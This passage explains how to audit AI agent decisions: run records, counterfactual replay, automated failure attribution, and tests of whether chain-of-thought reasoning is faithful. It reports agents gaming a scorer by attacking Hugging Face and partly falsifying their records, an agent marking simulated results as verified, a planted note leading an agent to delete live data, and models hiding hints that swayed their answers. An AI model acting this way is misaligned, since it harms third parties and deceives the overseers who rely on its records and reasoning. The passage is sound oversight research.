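Each model call is still opaque. The shop can see that the second call answered "yes" for a cracked lid, but not what in the model produced that answer. The usual reply is that a narrow question is much easier to test. The shop can run the call on 200 faults that its staff have already judged, replace the model, or give the question to an employee. The shop can then find where an error occurs without knowing why, which is often enough to fix it.

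The choice of steps also needs an explanation, such as why the program asks about the fault and not about how many refunds the customer has claimed this year. If a model chooses the steps anew for each case, two similar customers may face different questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which splits scientific questions into conditions and checks each one, acknowledges that such variation could weaken its guarantees. Meyerson and colleagues have experimented with letting agents vote on how to split a task, but a vote doesn't explain the choice. A shop can avoid the problem by fixing the steps in advance and justifying them once, as it would any other policy, but the program will then handle unusual cases badly.

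Text passed between steps can also carry more information than a reader notices. Suppose reading about the customer's audience leads the first call to write "badly cracked lid" instead of "cracked lid". The extra word may affect the second call's output, and a reviewer would see nothing odd. Concept-based models have a similar weakness. If the X-ray model passes on a probability of 0.83 for bone spurs instead of a plain yes, the exact number can carry information about something else in the image.

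Restricting the format helps. If the first call had to choose the fault from a list of ten, it could pass on at most 3.3 bits of information, whereas a paragraph can hold hundreds. But a short list loses details that may matter, and the audience could still affect the choice. The shop would have to rerun the call without the remark to find out whether it does.

### Who decides that the kettle is eligible

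In the refund program, the last condition formally determines eligibility, but it only combines values from earlier steps. For the cracked kettle, the order table supplies nine days since delivery and no previous refund. The judgment happens in the second model call, which determines whether the policy covers a cracked lid. If that call returns "unsure", the case should go to an employee, because the program as written would propose nothing.

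A reviewer can overrule the decision at several points, with different consequences:

| Value | What the reviewer can change | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Correct "cracked lid" after rereading the message | The harness repeats the second call and the final check |
| Covered | Replace "yes" with "no", citing the policy | The harness repeats only the final check, and no refund follows |
| Delivery date | Correct the order table | Every later decision about this order uses the new date |
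| 30-day limit | Change the program | The rule changes for every customer |

Overruling "covered" is the most useful of these, because it corrects one judgment without changing the facts or the policy. Its effect is also predictable, since only ordinary software runs after it. The reviewer has to act before the harness sends the refund.

The program has only two model calls, so if each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right about 98% of the time. That figure leaves out cases the program was not designed for. If the customer says the kettle was a gift and asks for the money to go to her sister, the first call will still return "kettle" and "cracked lid", and the program will propose a refund to whoever paid. Every step will look correct because none has a field for her request.

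## Recording and replaying a run to find what decided it

If a refund for a gifted kettle goes to the wrong person, the shop can best find out why from the record of the run. With a good record, the shop can also rerun the decision with one thing changed, which is the most direct test of what caused the mistake.

### What the record has to contain

To reconstruct a decision, the shop needs six kinds of information.

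| Item to store | What the shop loses without it |
|---|---|
| The exact input to every model call | It can't tell what the model knew, or run the decision again |
| The model version | A rerun may use a different model, because a supplier can update a model without changing its name |
| The sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words | A rerun may produce refunds more or less often than the original set-up did |
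| Every tool result, as the model received it | It can't distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable response to bad data, and looking up the order again returns today's version |
| Every approval, with what the approver saw | It can't tell whether an employee approved this refund or an earlier version of it |
| Every released effect, such as a payment request with its reference and the reply | It can't tell whether the money moved, and a restored agent may send it again |

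The harness should save the exact input it sends to the model on each call. Many harnesses shorten a long history before sending it, so a log of the full conversation may include a customer request that the model never received.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five dimensions for judging whether a record is good enough:

- **Action recoverability** is whether an auditor can reconstruct each action. A log entry showing that the agent queried a database, without the query or the result, is not enough.
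- **Lifecycle coverage** is whether the record includes retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handoffs. An email that a rule blocked once and an employee then approved has a different history from one that went out at the first attempt.
- **Policy checkability** is whether software can determine from the record that the agent followed a rule.
- **Responsibility attribution** is whether an auditor can trace an action back through every tool and agent to the person who started it.
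- **Evidence integrity** is whether someone could have altered the record without leaving a sign.

One field missing from a log can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the shop requires an employee to approve refunds above £100, but its log has no field for approvals. Nobody can then tell from the log whether any large refund followed the rule, however many other events the log contains.

Nian and colleagues rate a log's integrity from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log only accepts new entries. At level 2, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so a later change breaks the chain. At level 3, a digital signature lets outsiders verify the log. They cite a system that checks every tool call before it runs and keeps a level 3 record, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model usually takes at least a second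 to respond, so speed is a poor reason to keep a weaker log. A signed entry can still be wrong, though. If a refund succeeds but the reply gets lost, the harness will sign an error message.

### From a claim back to its evidence

A complete record can be too long to read through. Reviewers often start from a claim, such as "all tests pass", and want to know what supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and turns its record into a graph with three layers.

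Ordinary software copies the original messages, tool calls and results from the session into the bottom layer. A language model then groups them into evidence nodes, such as a file or a command with its output. It groups the evidence nodes into workflow nodes, which are phases of the task such as inspecting the data or validating the result. Links between nodes have six types, called "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked_by" and "supports". For example, a script "produces" a plot, which "supports" a claim in the final report.

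In one of two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. In its closing message, the agent mentioned one passing test run. The graph showed that an early test run had covered the function's main behaviour, and that the agent had later added a check for missing nodes and tested it separately. From this, a reviewer could see which test covered which part of the code.

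The two upper layers are a model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues warn that this interpretation can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records one click away. They haven't measured whether reviewers find more errors with the graph. A "supports" link also doesn't show that the evidence influenced the agent. The damage rule, for example, could justify the kettle refund without having caused it. To find out what influenced the agent, the shop has to run the decision again.

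### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. The same input can still produce different outputs, because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions.

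The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but a model performs billions of such operations, and their order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is processing at the same moment. The differences are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the output may then diverge completely.

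Deterministic inference, in which the same input always gives the same output, requires the same model weights, software and type of hardware. The software must also add numbers in a fixed order, however many requests the server handles at once. Sampling above temperature zero also requires the same sequence of random numbers. The fixed order usually slows inference somewhat, and users of a hosted model can't impose it on the provider. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models, and they couldn't get it on the one route they tried.

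The agent's surroundings can also vary. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The restored environment behaved differently from the original in nine of the 24 states with a 5% failure rate, and in 20 with a 20% rate. Five restored copies of the same state always matched each other because they all started from the same wrong place in the sequence of random numbers, so comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the fault. When the researchers also saved and restored the environment's position in that sequence, every copy matched the original.

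### Counterfactual replay, step by step

If a shop can't reproduce a run exactly, it can still compare how often a decision occurs under two conditions. In an invented example, a coding agent is tidying up a shop's database and reads a note in a project file claiming that one table is an unused test copy. The note is wrong, and the agent deletes a table of live orders. To find out whether the note was responsible, the shop can follow these steps:

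1. Restore the files, the database and the agent's context to just before the agent read the note, in a sealed copy with no access to live systems.
2. Continue from there several times without changing anything, and check that the copy behaves like the original.
3. Make a second copy that differs only in the note. Replacing it with a harmless note of the same length is better than removing it, because the length of an input can itself affect a model.
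4. Run each version 50 times with the original model and settings, and count the deletions.

The agent deletes the table in 41 of 50 replays with the misleading note (82%) and in 6 of 50 without it (12%). The difference is 70 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 50 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 50) = 0.70 ± 0.14

or about 56 to 84 points. With five replays of each version and the same rates, the margin would be about 44 points instead of 14.

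Swapping in harmless text is one of four edits that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe. A researcher can also repair an error in the history, insert an error, or attribute the same words to a different source. In an experiment they cite, Chen and colleagues changed the source of identical wrong claims, moving them between a model's own reasoning and text from a user, a tool or memory. This raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points.

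The starting point also affects what the replay measures. Suppose the shop restarted the run just before the deletion and removed only the note. The agent's context might still contain its own sentence "the note says this table is unused", a history that could never have occurred, and the model's reaction to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Starting before the agent reads the note avoids this problem and measures the note's whole effect, including anything it led the agent to look up or write.

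### What a difference of 70 points establishes

The replays show that the note made the deletion much more likely for this model, in this situation and with these settings. They don't prove that the note caused the original deletion, because the agent sometimes deletes the table without it. In 100 runs with the note, about 82 end in deletion, and at most about 12 of those would have done so without it. At least about 70 of the 82 deletions therefore depended on the note, so the chance that the original one did is at least about 85%, ignoring sampling error. The replays don't show how the model used the note, or whether it would believe a similar note about another table.

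Changing one element at a time can mislead when causes interact. Suppose the agent also queried the table and got an empty result. The table below shows two ways the note and the empty result might combine.

| What the agent sees | Deletions if it takes both | Deletions if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12% | 12% |
| Only the note | 12% | 82% |
| Only the empty result | 12% | 82% |
| Both | 82% | 82% |

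If the agent deletes the table only when it sees both, removing either one lowers the rate by 70 points. The two effects then add up to 140 points, twice the real total. If either is enough, removing one changes nothing, and a careless reviewer would conclude that neither mattered. Running all four combinations distinguishes these cases, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional element. Ten elements have 1,024 combinations, or 51,200 runs at 50 replays each.

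*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to handle interactions between causes. This method from game theory averages the effect of adding a cause over every possible order. In the example, the note and the empty result would each get 35 points of credit. These credits add up correctly, but they are the same in both columns, so they alone don't show whether correcting only the note could have prevented the deletion. So far, the method has passed tests only on artificial examples with known causes.

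*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a run and reruns the later ones. Some decisions can't be rerun because nobody can recreate the tools or the outside world, so it has a model predict the result instead. A prediction may help in choosing what to investigate, but it is weaker evidence than a replay.

### Finding the decisive step automatically

Replaying runs takes a lot of computation, so many researchers instead have a model read the finished record and identify the step at fault. But patterns in these records can be misleading. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks from an agent safety benchmark and found that 84.9% had reached the agent through responses from online services. The benchmark's designers had put the attack there in 84.6% of the tasks, so the pattern doesn't necessarily show a weakness in how agents handle such responses.

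*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of automated attribution, Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures by groups of agents answering research questions. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Models searched for this error by reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the error. The best accuracies were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

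Results have improved since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% for agents and 50.0% for steps with DuoTrace, a filter that narrows down the steps before another method chooses among them. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, but they vary widely with the kind of failure.

| Test set for RecordRoute | Kind of failure | Exact step found |
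|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs | Researchers inserted an error | 88.5% |
| TraceElephant, 218 runs | Natural | 27.1% |
| CatchBench, 126 runs | Natural | 37.5% |

Researchers built the Who&When Pro dataset by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives each failure a known cause, but the inserted errors may be unusually easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that reads the reasoning of one step at a time, so it can't check a step against the rest of the run. It still found 95% of the errors in one of the dataset's agent systems and 100% in another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found only 58.8% in the second system.

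Xu and Gao did not test RecordRoute, but it also scores each step separately, by its words and fragments of words. It found 86.8% of the errors in Who&When Pro even after Duan and colleagues had hidden the task and masked the content words. On agent systems absent from its training data, it found 49.0% across all runs, while always blaming the last step would have found 49.4%. The 88.5% therefore probably reflects how inserted errors are worded more than how agents fail. On natural failures, RecordRoute is most useful for shortening the search, since its top three candidates included the labelled step in 78% of the CatchBench runs.

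*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores diagnoses by replaying runs, without using labels. A model reads a failed run in a simulated shop's back office and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, makes the change and lets the original agent continue from there five times. It subtracts the success rate of five replays with the agent's own action from the success rate with the change, so that recoveries that would have happened anyway don't count. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points on 62 failures, though its lead over the others may be due to chance. There were five failures that no model could repair.

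A successful repair at one step shows that the run could still have succeeded from there, but the original mistake may have come earlier. A model that was good at diagnosing failures wasn't necessarily good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining finished runs but the weakest of five models at intervening while a run was in progress.

### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

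Identifying the decisive step doesn't explain how the error started or whether anyone could have noticed it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied these questions in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, an instance of Claude read the whole record and filled in a 38-field form. It had to identify the earliest fault that led to the final failure and cite the lines that supported its answers.

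In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the visible failure usually came after a further 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, the most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%). Claude traced the fault to the same step as the human label in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, to an earlier step in 37, and to a later one in 11. Where Claude chose an earlier step, the median gap was three steps. In those runs, the agent's plan or notes usually already contained a false assumption, and the agent merely acted on it at the labelled step.

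In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared in the record before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents usually responded by changing their next action while keeping the belief, and no response completely removed the false belief or faulty plan behind the problem.

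This limits what a rollback can achieve. According to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the problem lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the fault had spread to state that the agent shared with others. The share of runs that a rollback could fix may be lower for agents that handle money, because the sample included no run in which an agent changed an outside system such as a bank account.

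Wang and colleagues did not restore any of the runs, so these figures are Claude's judgments about what would have worked. Nor did they have a person review a sample of the annotations, and they expect a review might change some of the categories. The finding about ignored evidence is probably more reliable than the one about restoring, because a reader can look up the cited lines.

One of their findings comes from a text search that doesn't depend on Claude. In 26 of the 184 Who&When runs, the model supplier's content filter crashed the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those 26, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25. Some of their labels may still be right, since an agent could have made a decisive error before the crash. But a reviewer who reads only what the agents wrote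 could easily miss that the final answer came from the harness.

### Reconstructing what hundreds of agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on cybersecurity tasks when many of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the agents' decisions from logs. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought.

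They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents believed that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had reached an answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built such a check. Someone who looked only at the scorer's code would therefore have struggled to explain the agents' behaviour.

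The word "seemed" is appropriate. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". Their data was missing a small part of the relevant activity. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. The investigators also misread some of the material at first. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

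The scale of the messaging makes it fairly clear what the agents were working on. Why they did it is less certain, because the explanation relies partly on their reasoning text, which may not reflect what drove them. Replays in a sealed environment could test METR's explanation. It would be much stronger if agents attacked far less often when told that the scorer ignored transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done worse things in other circumstances, which they can't learn from a log of what happened.

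### How well people read the records

Human readers find this work slow and uncertain too. Three experts in AI agents labelled the Who&When failures, spending 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. It often took this long because they had to revisit the websites an agent had used and check whether the information was there. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, then checked each other's work.

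Zhang and colleagues treated the agreed labels as the correct answers, so their figures measure effort and doubt but not how often the experts were right. Measuring accuracy requires records in which the location of the error is already known. Anthropic's testers had a 13.6% catch rate in a test of that kind, but they were approving single commands in the middle of other work, not studying a finished run.

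A shop could measure its own reviewers by planting errors in copies of old records. If the reviewers found 60 of 100, their catch rate would be 60%, give or take about ten points. The planted errors would have to look like natural ones, or the reviewers might learn to recognise odd wording, as Xu and Gao's classifier did.

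## Testing whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Anyone reviewing a failed run will spend much of their time on the agent's chain of thought, because no other part of the record gives reasons. Counterfactual replay can show that one remark changed the decision and that the chain of thought did not mention it. Judging the chain of thought as a whole requires a fuller account of what it has to get right.

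### Four conditions for faithful reasoning

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions that reasoning text must meet to be faithful. For the refund agent, they work like this:

- **Causal relevance** means that each step affects the outcome. Suppose someone changes "delivery was nine days ago" to "delivery was 90 days ago" in the agent's reasoning. If the refund still goes ahead, that step was irrelevant.
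- **Causal dependence** means that the decision results from the reasoning. If the agent refunds the customer because of her large audience and then writes a correct argument about the 30-day rule, the argument is only a rationalisation.
- **Completeness** means that the text includes every important cause. If the cracked lid and the audience both contributed to the refund, a text that mentions only the lid is incomplete.
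- **Soundness** means that each step follows correctly. "Delivery was 40 days ago, so the order is within the 30-day limit" is unsound.

Completeness requires the text to report only the causes that mattered, not every internal operation. Soundness fits less well with the other conditions, because an agent that made the 40-day mistake and reported it would be describing its decision accurately. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but they still call the four conditions jointly necessary. A reviewer can judge separately whether the reasoning was sound.

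### A hint test with numbers

The most common test plants a suggestion in the model's input and checks whether the reasoning text mentions it. Suppose the shop has 1,000 old complaints, and its agent can respond to each with a refund, a replacement, a repair or a refusal. The test has four steps:

1. Run every case and record the agent's response.
2. Run every case again with an added line saying that a supervisor favours a particular response, picked at random from the three that the agent did not choose.
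3. Keep the cases in which the agent switched to the suggested response.
4. Count how many of the reasoning texts in those cases give the supervisor's opinion as a reason.

If the agent switches in 240 cases and 90 of the texts cite the supervisor, the acknowledgement rate is 90 ÷ 240, or 37.5%.

Some of those 240 responses would have changed anyway, because the model's output is partly random. To estimate how many, the shop can run the cases a third time with a harmless line of the same length and count how often the agent switches to the response named in the supervisor's line. If this happens in 40 cases, the supervisor's line caused only about 200 of the 240 switches. The corrected rate then depends on how many of the texts in the other 40 cases cite the supervisor. It is 90 ÷ 200, or 45%, if none do, and (90 − 40) ÷ 200, or 25%, if all do.

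A hint test mainly checks whether the agent's stated reasoning is complete, and only with respect to the planted hint. An agent that acknowledges every planted opinion may still leave the customer's audience out of its stated reasoning.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues published the first influential results of this kind in 2023. They arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B, which led GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to pick that position on new questions even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the models justified their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

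*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint to test models that had learned to write long reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have traced one model's internal computation as it worked backwards from a planted answer.

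*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and similar hints. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that a written hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning text relied on the hint in 7,161 of these cases (69.7%). A second method counted a text as faithful if it contained certain keywords, and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

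| What the hint said | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
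| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods score the same texts, but their rates for the professor hint differ by 43 points. This is probably because the keyword search counts any mention of the professor's view, while the judge counts only texts that depend on it.

Under the stricter judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. The difference isn't good evidence of an improvement because, as Young explains, the new hints were more explicit, the judge may have accepted looser acknowledgements, and the hosted model may have changed. Young also counts every switch to the suggested answer as caused by the hint. Running the models with their randomness setting at zero should have reduced chance switches, but may not have eliminated them.

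The differences between models are more informative because all 12 faced the same questions. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the variation.

In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, although a short final answer may just leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an employee who reads only the agent's closing message would miss most of these influences.

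*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure for 11 models tested in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 394 of 1,908 trials (20.7%). This rate is not comparable with Chen and colleagues' or Young's because it includes trials in which the hint did not affect the answer, and a model that ignores a bad hint has much less reason to mention it.

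Mehta also tried to get the models to acknowledge hints more often. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference (21.8%). Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but they also reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that had none. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 points. Mehta found acknowledgements by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a sentence saying that there was no hint could have counted as a report of one. Both the 100% and the 68.2% may therefore be too high.

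When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, 99.4% said yes. Mehta interprets this as deliberate omission. But the original question was still in the models' input when they replied, so they could have first noticed the hint then. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, their replies were new text written in response to a leading question.

Neither Young nor Mehta tested current models such as GPT-6 Astra.

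### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

A researcher can also keep the question the same and alter the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues introduced several such tests in 2023. In the truncation test, the researcher cuts the reasoning off partway and has the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the missing reasoning probably had little effect on it. In the corruption test, the researcher adds a mistake to one step, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did in their work on splitting questions between model calls. Lanham and colleagues found that models' reliance on their reasoning varied widely between tasks.

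In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. The model may have memorised the fact, or another part of its computation may have taken over when the step disappeared. If edited reasoning looks unlike anything the model would write, a changed answer may also be a reaction to the strange text.

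Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the loss of confidence instead of waiting for the answer to change. Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Their measure starts from the lead of the right answer over its closest rival:

margin = (highest score of a correct token − highest score of any other token) ÷ *S*

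Here *S* is the typical spread of that model's scores, which makes different models easier to compare. The researchers then corrupt one step, delete all the later steps and measure the margin again. The result is the normalised logit difference decay, or NLDD:

NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) ÷ |clean margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the NLDD is −50, which means the mistake made the correct answer more likely.

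Ye and colleagues tested three models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters on 100 problems from each of three tasks. In a school arithmetic problem, for example, they changed "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs". The average NLDD on arithmetic was above 96 for Llama and DeepSeek, and 61.5 for Gemma. On logic puzzles, Gemma answered 99% correctly but had an NLDD of −52.5, so its correct answers evidently did not depend on the written steps.

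The paper's best-known claim is that models have a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the chain of thought, and that later steps contribute little or do harm. Ye and colleagues place the horizon at the step where corrupting the reasoning lowers the model's confidence most. Their results fit the claim only loosely.

| Task | Steps | Horizon for Llama | Horizon for DeepSeek | Horizon for Gemma |
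|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps to discount. A low NLDD is also ambiguous. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, it may mean that the model did not rely on the step, or that the earlier steps were already enough. This evidence does not justify skipping the last quarter of an agent's reasoning during review.

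### Steps that look important and steps that are

A reviewer with a long reasoning text has to decide which steps deserve attention. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the wording helps. They define a step's importance as its effect on the chance of reaching the answer that the model eventually gave:

importance = chance of that answer after the step − chance of that answer before it

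They estimated each chance by having the model continue from that point 50 times. This avoids unnatural edits, because the model wrote all the text itself.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake and should check, in sentences that looked equally important. The first check made no difference. The second found a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the chance that the model would give its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

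Such turning points were rare. In the main test, on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other models to identify the turning points from the text and compared their scores with a noise ceiling, the score a perfect judge could reach given the uncertainty in the measurements. The best judge without special training scored a ninth of this ceiling.

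Training helped, but mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, 55–60% were real turning points in wrong responses (the ceiling was about 61%), compared with 8–16% in correct ones (the ceiling was about 72%). Part of the difference may be that the turning point in a wrong response is often the final answer itself, which is easy to spot. A model may therefore help a shop find where a bad decision went wrong, but it is much less reliable at explaining a good one.

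The results cover small Qwen models on mathematics problems, so they may not hold for an agent's reasoning about refunds. A step can also be necessary without being important in this sense. Suppose the refund agent always looks up the delivery date and applies the 30-day rule correctly. The refund depends on both steps, but neither changes the chance of a refund, because the agent takes both in every continuation.

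Du and colleagues also combined their measure with a hint test on 100 moral questions. At least one turning point appeared in 58% of the responses without a hint but only 15% of those with one, and the model's answer matched the hint 95% of the time. The hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, and a reader could miss this even if the text mentioned the hint.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

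Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests don't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. An explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't match the model's actual reasoning, and incomplete if it matches but leaves something out, as any short account of billions of operations must. They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed their answer. They then looked for signs that the chains of thought that left out the hint had still influenced the answer.

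In cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% of the time in one. This shows that some reasoning affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint. In many other cases, removing the reasoning made no difference.

Their second argument is that a model may mention the hint if it gets more attempts. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses mentions the hint. If *n* responses switched to the suggested answer and *c* of them mention the hint, this is

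faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for Gemma reached nearly 90% with 16 responses. The other two small models stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks, extra responses made little difference.

The rise that Zaman and Srivastava interpret as a sign of incompleteness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula can never give a lower figure for a larger *k*. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses to each question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%. If it almost never mentioned the metadata, the figure would stay low. An agent also acts on one response, so a customer gains little from an honest explanation that would have appeared in one of 15 others.

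The third argument is the strongest. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that the model had written after seeing the hint, but that didn't mention it, and attached that reasoning to the question without the hint. For the professor hint, this raised the probability of the suggested answer for every small model and task they tested, so part of the hint's influence had passed through the reasoning. Likewise, if the customer's audience led the refund agent to write "badly cracked lid", that phrase could be a real cause of the refund without revealing the audience's influence.

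The judge model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31% against their own annotations, so most of the mentions it reported were wrong and it missed most of the real ones. This affects faithful@*k* in particular, because one false detection among 16 responses counts as a success. They repeated the tests that alter or remove the reasoning, using only texts that contain none of the hint's words, and report that those findings did not change.

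Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of it is still dangerous. They also distinguish between kinds of failure. Reasoning that conceals the effect of a hint is actively misleading. It is partly useful when the model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then silently uses the correct value, 13. Reasoning that omits an internal shortcut may be useful once someone has validated it.

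Much of the dispute is therefore about whether completeness is part of faithfulness. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a hint that reversed the answer is an important cause, so a text that omits it is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava would call the same text incomplete if the rest of it matched the computation. The choice of word matters little to a reviewer who wants to know why the shop paid this customer and not another, but it matters more to a programmer who wants to know whether correcting a step in the text would change the decision, because an incomplete text can still be useful for that.

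Another argument for trusting reasoning text is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without it. If an agent has to compare 20 suppliers and can't do so in a single pass, it must write down intermediate results and use them, so the text is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues take this argument seriously and conclude that researchers should evaluate faithfulness task by task. But they note that a model may use its reasoning in one case and write reasoning that didn't produce its answer in another. The extra text may also help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In one experiment they cite, researchers added meaningless filler tokens, which gave models more room to compute, and the models solved problems they had previously failed.

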